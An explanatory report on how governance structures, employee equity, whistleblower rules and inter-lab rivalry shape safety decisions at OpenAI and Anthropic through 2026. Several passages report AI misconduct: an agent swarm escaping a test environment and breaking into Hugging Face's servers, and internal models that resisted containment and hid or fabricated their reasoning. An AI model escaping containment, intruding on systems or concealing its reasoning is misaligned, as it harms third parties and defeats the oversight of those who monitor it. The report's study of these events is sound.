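The Harvard chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic both guarded against the wrong people. They limited what shareholders could do, then gave large stakes to employees and suppliers. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because the lab cannot operate without them and they also own a large share of its future profits. A superstakeholder who dislikes a decision can bring the lab to a halt, while an ordinary shareholder can only vote against it or sell.

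Employees on a fixed salary usually want a stable company, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. Equity can reverse that preference. In the example from the discussion of investors, the slow plan pays owners 2 for certain, while the fast plan pays them 5 half the time and nothing otherwise. An employee's stock is therefore worth 25% more on average under the fast plan. But the company also has a 50% chance of failing, which would leave the employee without pay while looking for work.

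If being out of work would cost the employee $250,000, the fast plan costs them an average of $125,000 in lost pay. A stake worth $500,000 under the slow plan gains the same amount on average under the fast plan, so an employee with a bigger stake prefers the fast plan. The threshold is much lower for AI researchers, because another lab would hire them almost immediately. This assumes that people care only about the average outcome, but someone whose whole fortune is in one company's stock might be more cautious.

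Startups pay in equity because they have little cash and skilled people are expensive. OpenAI also paid Microsoft in equity, and a large part of Microsoft's investment reportedly came as cloud computing credits. The labs could hardly have avoided creating superstakeholders, because the people and companies they most needed could demand the largest stakes.

### Was it really about the money?

The Harvard chapter offers this as a possible account of the crisis, and concedes that outsiders may never fully know what happened. It points to the timing, when a share sale was at risk and investors were talking about a valuation of zero. But other motives could have led to the same letter.

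Staff may have signed the letter calling for Altman's return partly out of loyalty. He had led OpenAI through the launch of ChatGPT, and they may have wanted a successful leader back whatever happened to their stock. Some may also have feared that less careful labs would take OpenAI's place if it fell apart. Once most of their colleagues had signed, employees who held out would have been conspicuous.

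The directors' silence probably mattered as well. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations despite many requests. People who get no explanation for a popular chief executive's removal have reason to doubt the board's judgment, even if they own no stock.

Ilya Sutskever's behavior is hard to explain by money alone. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, voted to dismiss Altman, but days later he signed the employees' letter and expressed regret. Someone thinking mainly about the share price would not have started the crisis. He seems to have changed course when he saw that the company might collapse.

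The number of signatures doesn't show why employees signed, because any of these motives would have led nearly everyone to sign. It would help to know whether people with a lot of stock signed sooner than recent hires with very little. Microsoft's offer doesn't make their motives clear either. It let employees threaten to leave without risking unemployment, but those who actually left would have given up their OpenAI stock unless Microsoft made up the loss. So for anyone who cared about that stock, the threat was useful mainly as a way to get Altman back.

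Employees probably acted for a mix of reasons. Their stock gave them a lot to lose, and the directors' silence left the board with few defenders. How much each contributed matters for designing a lab's governance. A board that prepared its case, explained it to staff and had a respected successor ready might have won if silence and loyalty were decisive, but a better explanation would have changed few minds if the main reason was money. In either case, the directors' legal authority gave them no way to make 700 people stay.

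### What came out in court

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from OpenAI's technology. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Juries can reject a lawsuit for many reasons, so the verdict does not show that OpenAI kept to its original purpose. Musk also owned a competitor, which gave him a commercial interest in the result.

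The testimony is better evidence about incentives than the verdict is. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. They have reputations to defend, but their account is consistent with what they said in 2023, and it suggests the crisis was partly about trust and not only a conflict between safety and profit.

Voting rules can't solve the principal–agent problem between a lab's directors and its executives. Outside directors learn most of what they know about the lab from those executives. If the chief executive gives them an incomplete picture, they may not find out about a dangerous decision until it is too late to change it, even though they can dismiss the person who made it. OpenAI's employees also heard little of the directors' case when they had to choose sides.

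### Paying people to protect the mission

If equity leads employees to favor speed, a lab could make their equity depend on its safety record. The Harvard chapter considers giving staff more shares at the end of a three-year period if the lab meets its safety goals, and fewer if it has accidents.

It would be hard to judge whether the lab had met its goals. Many companies already tie executives' pay to social and environmental targets, and one study cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always hit them, because the companies set easy targets. A board that had drifted toward profit would be a poor judge. The chapter therefore favors having an outside body like Anthropic's trust decide.

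A three-year wait is long enough to see whether a model leaked private data, but a flaw in today's research might cause a disaster much later, after the researcher has collected the shares. A longer wait would catch more of these flaws, but few people would accept a job that withheld most of their pay for ten or twenty years.

Another approach is to pay staff in cash and raise the money from lenders who care about the mission. Legal scholars have designed bonds that a company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon those goals. Suppose a lab raises $1 billion through such a bond. Dropping the mission would cost its owners $1 billion, and an employee with 0.1% of the stock would lose $1 million. That might dissuade the employee from supporting a small compromise, but not one that would make the lab $10 billion.

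Very few lenders would accept those terms, and a lab with commitments as large as Anthropic's could not rely on them.

### Directors who do too much

Most critics of these structures expect the directors to do too little for safety. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, agree that this can happen but warn that directors may also act so drastically that they hurt both the investors and the mission. They see this danger in what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors can't dismiss these guardians, and nobody can pay them by results because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity.

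They know of only three companies that have had guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission". The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission.

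Customers boycotted Unilever in response, several US states sold their holdings in it, and the two sides ended up in court. The directors' attempt to end the sales led Unilever, in 2022, to give the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, so the directors can no longer impose costs on Unilever.

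Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The ice cream dispute can't account for all of that, because investors also disliked Unilever's attempt to buy a large healthcare business from GlaxoSmithKline, which became public in January 2022. But the directors failed by their own standard regardless of the share price. Fried disclosed having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

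Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as the second such failure. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe lab, but he ended up back in charge, most of them lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors. Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission".

That claim goes further than the evidence supports, because nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be today if the board had done nothing. Some of the same researchers might have left anyway. In a post summarizing their paper, Fried and Reiter write more cautiously that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe. In the paper, they say they don't know whether OpenAI having such guardians is good for society.

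Their criticism and the Harvard chapter's are more compatible than they first appear. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to take a drastic step but too little practical power to see it through. The same was true at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever still controlled operations and finance. A board that could delay a particular model, and had enough information to know when it should, might have achieved more than one whose main power was to dismiss the chief executive.

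### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and now has something closer to that narrower power. Its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Anthropic has the same legal form, which requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

That duty is weak by itself. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over the public purpose, so members of the public can't use this rule even if the company harmed them. The law mainly protects directors who choose to put safety ahead of profit, and does little to make other directors do the same.

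The stronger protection at OpenAI comes from the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can also block company decisions related to safety. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors must ignore investors' interests on those matters.

Investors have hardly more legal control over the directors of OpenAI's foundation than they had in 2023, but those directors have become less independent of the managers they oversee. All but one of them also sit on the company's board, and Fried says that Altman selected the current members. Fried doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, but thinks that a structure should be judged over decades, because different people will eventually hold the same powers.

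Directors who sit on both boards will know more about the company and its staff than the old board did. But when the foundation reviews a decision by the company's board, its directors are mostly reviewing their own decisions.

State attorneys general are a more independent check, because the restructuring needed their agreement and they required the foundation to focus on safety and security. Fried suspects that OpenAI will ask them to relax those terms if investors balk at the structure when it tries to go public.

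### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, had more freedom to design their company because they did not start from a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and has seats for five trustees. The board chose the first trustees, and trustees have since elected each other for one-year terms.

In October 2026 one of the trust's five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

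Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust has been slow to use even these powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held each of the seven board seats in early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to four seats but had left one empty since May. Its directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats instead of a majority, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie.

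It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected safety. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue them. The Harvard chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost the company money, but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing an unsafe but profitable strategy.

The founders' special share, which Anthropic created for the November offering, elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The seven co-founders decide by majority how it votes, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days.

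A founder can give away as much as 98% of their stock and still keep a say over the special share, according to Lichtenberg. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Doing so would weaken the financial motive for speed, but the remaining $4 billion or so would still be a lot to have in one company.

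| Who holds the power | Who chooses them | Who can remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | The foundation's own board | Not investors; attorneys general can go to court |
| OpenAI Group's directors | The foundation | The foundation |
| Anthropic's trustees | The other trustees | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Most of Anthropic's directors | The trust | The trust |
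| Anthropic's other directors | The founders, through their special share | The founders |
| Either lab's chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |

### Who can end the trust?

Before the offering, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter call this power a kill switch, while Anthropic calls it a failsafe. Fried and Reiter think it explains why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's, since trustees who know that investors can dismiss them have reason not to go too far. They also admit that it gives the trustees less power to protect the mission when investors disagree with them.

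Anthropic did not publish the full terms. In October, loops went through the company's charter, which contained no way for shareholders to overrule the trust, so that power was presumably set out in the trust's own unpublished agreement.

A switch of this kind makes the takeover bid in Hart and Zingales's theory possible again. A bidder could buy enough shares to end the trust, install directors who would drop costly safeguards, and sell at a profit once the share price rose. Each existing shareholder would have the same reason to sell to the bidder as the owner of 100 shares in the earlier example.

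The offering appears to have closed that route. Anthropic asked its shareholders beforehand to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. If the founders' votes count on a decision about the trust, outside shareholders can't reach even a simple majority without them. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' special stock lets them vote only on a few specified protections, and this may be one of them.

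If Mowshowitz is right, the kill switch still exists, but investors can no longer use it on their own. The people who can are the founders and staff, whom the Harvard chapter would call superstakeholders. Fried and Reiter expected trustees to hold back for fear of investors, but in that case the trustees now have more reason to worry about the people who run the company.

Anthropic's trust is better protected against outside investors than against the company's own staff. If the directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, employees might be able to join the founders in voting to end the trust and then bring Amodei back. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Altman reinstated.

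Whether that makes Anthropic safer depends on what founders and employees want. If they care more about safety than outside investors do, shifting the power to override the trust to them was an improvement, and they could use the founders' votes to resist shareholders who wanted more speed. If they come to favor speed themselves, because of the value of their stock or fear of a rival, the trust can't stop them for long.

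A well-designed structure also binds only the lab that adopts it. Fried and Reiter expect labs without guardians to take whatever profitable opportunities a guarded lab gives up. There are few signs that guardians will spread through the industry. When Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, later founded their own AI companies, neither adopted such a structure.

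## What have researchers inside the labs done with their objections?

If a lab's directors and trustees can't slow it down, researchers who think it is taking too much risk can still try, by objecting from inside or by quitting. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit. He also noticed that the people who care most about an organization's failings often leave first, so the organization loses the critics it most needs.

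Some safety researchers at OpenAI seem to have left over their objections in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and went to work for Anthropic.

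### Why both choices are costly

Researchers who quit give up their salary and any stock that hasn't vested, and they no longer see what the lab is doing. Those who stay and object may lose a promotion or their job, and confidentiality agreements limit whom they can tell. Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a leaked description of a security hole could help a thief steal a model, but the same agreements can hide a careless safety test.

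Many researchers also believe that a less careful person would take their place. If a safety researcher would catch a dangerous flaw in a new model 10% of the time and a replacement would catch it 7% of the time, leaving raises the chance of missing the flaw by 3 percentage points. A public resignation is then worthwhile if it does more good than that increase does harm. People who make models more capable often say that the lab would hire someone else and go just as fast. If so, their leaving wouldn't slow the lab, and the lab would lose only whatever extra caution they bring.

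Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, rejected this reasoning when he resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". They believe no rival would be as responsible, which is the argument about replacements applied to a whole company.

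Two of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

People who leave the labs object to different things. At least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February 2026 (Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, warned that "the world is in peril". An OpenAI researcher quit that week over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

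### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. If they refused, they could lose stock they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left in April 2024, although the stock made up most of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* that May. OpenAI dropped them within days and released most former employees from their promises. Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested stock. But the terms could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced them.

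Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what employees could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published a letter, "A Right to Warn", complaining that they could raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI (New York Post, 2024), and six signed anonymously (The Hill).

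The signers asked labs to stop banning criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted labs to tolerate open criticism that revealed no trade secrets, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

Ordinary whistleblower laws would have given these researchers little protection. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and in 2024 hardly any law covered how a lab should test a frontier model. An employee who believed that a release endangered thousands of people might therefore have had no violation to report.

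### What California now protects

California filled part of this gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a violation of the law itself or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Labs cannot punish these employees for such reports or use contracts to prevent them. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how they are responding.

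The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not extend this protection to someone who talks to a journalist or an outside safety organization.

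### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 letter asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means developing AI more slowly than is technically possible. The signers wanted the ability to do this, but did not say that anyone should start now. Unlike "A Right to Warn", the letter did not accuse the signers' employers of anything.

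Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signing was therefore much safer than speaking out had been in 2024. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day it was released. The letter had 1,324 signers by early August.

Many of the signers were senior. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, they included the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passed on a count of signers that compares them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

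| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The Google figure is probably a little too high, because some signers work in other parts of Google. The employee counts also include salespeople and recruiters, so they don't show what share of researchers signed. Many people may not have seen the letter by the first evening.

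The signers gave very different reasons in their comments:

- David Clyde, who works on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown".
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.
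- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that a badly designed slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.

The letter could attract all of these people because its demands were so modest. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could well wipe out humanity, complained that it played down the danger. He objected to phrases like "to realize AI's potential", which present AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it. Both have a point, because a stronger letter would have had fewer signatures, but readers would have learned more from each one.

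### What a public letter can change

A letter can matter even if nobody learns anything new about AI from it, because it can show researchers how many of their colleagues share their objections. Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a model they thought too dangerous, as long as at least 300 colleagues refused too. If each of the 600 believes that only 100 others feel the same way, none of them will refuse.

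Telling each of them the true number in private might not help. A researcher who learned that 600 people agreed could still think the other 599 hadn't heard, and so keep quiet. A public list of 600 names shows everyone how many people agree, and that everyone else can see it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Schulman hoped the letter would help create it.

The same reasoning applies between companies, since in the stag hunt a lab holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in both China and the US see that the others also want to slow down. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees made a similar argument in a letter about military AI. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where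 the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

But a letter creates common knowledge only of what its signers agreed to. "Pacing the Frontier" established that many people at rival labs want the option to slow down. Klingner's version of common knowledge requires knowing how many would use that option, which the letter did not establish. Signing is also much easier than giving up a lead, so a lab can't infer from the letter that its rivals would hold back.

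### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Jasmine Wang, who says she coined the term "pacing", signed the July letter. About two months later, OpenAI dismissed her and two other safety employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The news came out on October 1.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to examine what had happened, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was also trying to get several labs to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of dangerous behavior.

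OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

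The three published their own account on October 8. In an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a different reason for the dismissal:

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
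| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it; she reported the mistake within minutes |

The two accounts may overlap. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to a safety evaluator, and a company can sincerely object only to the breach. Much depends on what the rules were at the time. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still working them out during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for not publishing details, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether it applied its rules fairly.

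OpenAI has had disputes like this before. In 2024 it fired two researchers for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had only shared a safety planning document with outside researchers for comments. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO). These cases don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent, because a company with thousands of employees will sometimes fire safety staff for real misconduct.

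The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three. People who work with outside evaluators now know that they could lose their jobs over it, but not exactly what would get them fired. California's law might not help them, since it does not protect reports made to METR. Later in October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

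### Models that staff don't trust

Employees' doubts about specific models became public in November 2026, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who described models that were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a harmless version of it.

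Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

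OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports this point, because the models involved had not been released. Internal use would also let a lab benefit from a stronger model in its own research while outsiders saw less of what it was doing.

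Two dozen sources are enough to establish that these debates were happening, but not how common each view was. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees, according to July LinkedIn figures, and people who are worried have more reason than others to call a journalist.

### How many want to slow down?

There seems to be no public survey of how fast lab employees want AI development to go. The best-known surveys cover machine learning researchers in general, and their questions are about the chance of disaster, not the right speed. The letter doesn't show what speed employees want either, because people could sign it while opposing a slowdown and might not sign it for many reasons. One OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause.

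The evidence only partly supports a split between safety staff who want caution and capability staff who want speed. Murati's job as referee suggests such a divide at OpenAI, but several people who train OpenAI's models signed the letter, as did Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic. Joseph wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. Coxon also worked on training. Most signers gave no job title, or only "member of technical staff", so nobody can tell from the list how many worked on safety and how many on capabilities.

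Marks says that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). If that is true, leaders' ignorance of the risks doesn't explain why labs keep developing AI, which weakens the complaint that executives are out of touch. But Marks was describing personal impressions, and senior people can worry about AI in general while underestimating a problem with a particular model.

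Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. This is consistent with Coxon's view that OpenAI employees "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, which may have made it easier for their staff to sign too.

### Have the objections changed any decisions?

Staff have won more freedom to speak. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms after people exposed them, and SB 53 grants part of what the "Right to Warn" signers asked for. It is much harder to find a model that a lab declined to train or release because its staff objected.

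The pauses in the summer of 2026 are the best candidates for cases where objections changed what the labs did. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training partly in response to the July letter. But both were also investigating models that had broken into other organizations' systems, and Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's pause, so the breach probably mattered more than the letter. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model when Nolan wrote.

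OpenAI itself slowed the release of Astra after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Employees run the tests that produce such findings, so in a sense they did change the decision. Objections that come with test results and trigger a procedure the lab has already agreed to may well be more effective than open letters. They also leave less of a public record, so outsiders could be underestimating staff influence.

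Astra also shows the limits of that influence. Pachocki said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", meaning toward models whose reasoning nobody can check. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which the company itself said was harder to monitor, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates. If OpenAI's chief scientist couldn't prevent this, or didn't think it was worth delaying a release, a junior researcher would have had little chance of stopping it.

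Researchers can exert more pressure by threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back. "Pacing the Frontier" contains no such threat and directs its request to the government. A mass refusal to work on a dangerous model might succeed, but staff would first have to agree on which model was too dangerous, and the signers did not even agree on whether AI development was already too fast.

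## How do conflicts inside labs and rivalry between labs feed each other?

Rivalry between labs can change who wins an argument inside one of them, and the outcome can make the rivalry worse. This happens through money, jobs, the founding of new labs, and the case executives can make to worried staff.

### The cost of keeping up

A lab that can't pay for its next model out of sales depends on outside funders. In a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the cost of building a model of any given quality was falling about fourfold a year, while spending on the best models was rising about tenfold. These figures suggest that much of a lab's need for money comes from trying to stay at the frontier, since matching last year's best model would cost about a quarter of what it did then, while building this year's best would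 cost about ten times as much.

Competition explains only part of that spending. A lab with no competitors would also pay more for a better model if customers valued it enough. But it could wait for the price to fall, while a lab with a rival close behind usually feels it has to spend now.

ChatGPT's release set off the commercial race, and within months Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The investment deepened OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, and that dependence gave Microsoft much of its influence when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman later in 2023.

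Anthropic has since made large commitments of its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about deals for $500 billion in computing power. Amodei replied that such deals are ordinary business. They are, but they can still commit a lab to rapid growth, even if nobody there decides to put speed before safety.

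### Job offers from rivals

A threat to resign works best when the employee has somewhere else to go. An AI researcher sought by several labs loses little by leaving, while the employer loses someone with scarce skills and may strengthen a competitor. In November 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable.

Competition for staff also pushes labs to pay in stock, which gives employees more reason to favor growth. But it can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, although he is describing his own company's success and the anecdote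 doesn't include an example of a practice that spread this way.

Rivals' job offers can help or hurt safety, depending on what the most sought-after researchers care about. If those researchers mainly want to work on the strongest models, a lab that slows down alone will lose them. There is no public case of lab staff threatening a mass walkout to stop a model.

### Dissenters who start new labs

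Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 with colleagues who founded Anthropic with him. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders generally agreed with his group that models would keep improving with more computing power and data. But the two sides disagreed about how much care this called for, he said, and his group "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously."

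OpenAI thus lost some of the people most worried about safety and gained a competitor that knew how to build the same technology. Amodei gives only one side of the story, and he has a company to promote, but the split added another lab regardless of who was right.

Two later companies fit the pattern less clearly. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. He was objecting to commercial incentives, though he didn't openly accuse OpenAI. When Murati left OpenAI that September, she said she wanted time and space for her own exploration. Her company, Thinking Machines, set out to make AI easier to understand and customize. She didn't cite a safety dispute, although founders often have good reasons to keep a quarrel private.

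In Gan's racing model, adding competitors makes each lab less willing to slow down. With two labs, each will accept a month's delay only if an extra month for everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0%. That threshold rises to 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). These figures assume that every lab is an equal contender. A start-up with few chips would add less pressure because it would have little chance of winning the prize.

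### The argument that a rival would be worse

When staff object, an executive can answer that slowing down would let a less careful company take the lead. Staff can't easily refute this, because most of the evidence about how careful a rival is stays inside that company.

Zarkesh thinks this argument explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. Zarkesh recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. Any decision that might put Anthropic behind seemed to require very strong evidence.

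The clearest documented case is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, which Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the danger as a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and the faster pace gives labs a reason to weaken them further.

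The argument also gives a lab a reason to think badly of its competitors. Zarkesh points out that if Anthropic's staff came to believe OpenAI was nearly as careful as they were, they would find it harder to justify racing against it. In the stag hunt described earlier, a lab holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. A lab whose reason for existing depends on distrusting its rivals will have trouble being that confident in them, even if they deserve it.

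Labs don't always act on their fear of rivals, though. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with recently delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of rivals could also lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks (Axios).

### How the pressures multiply

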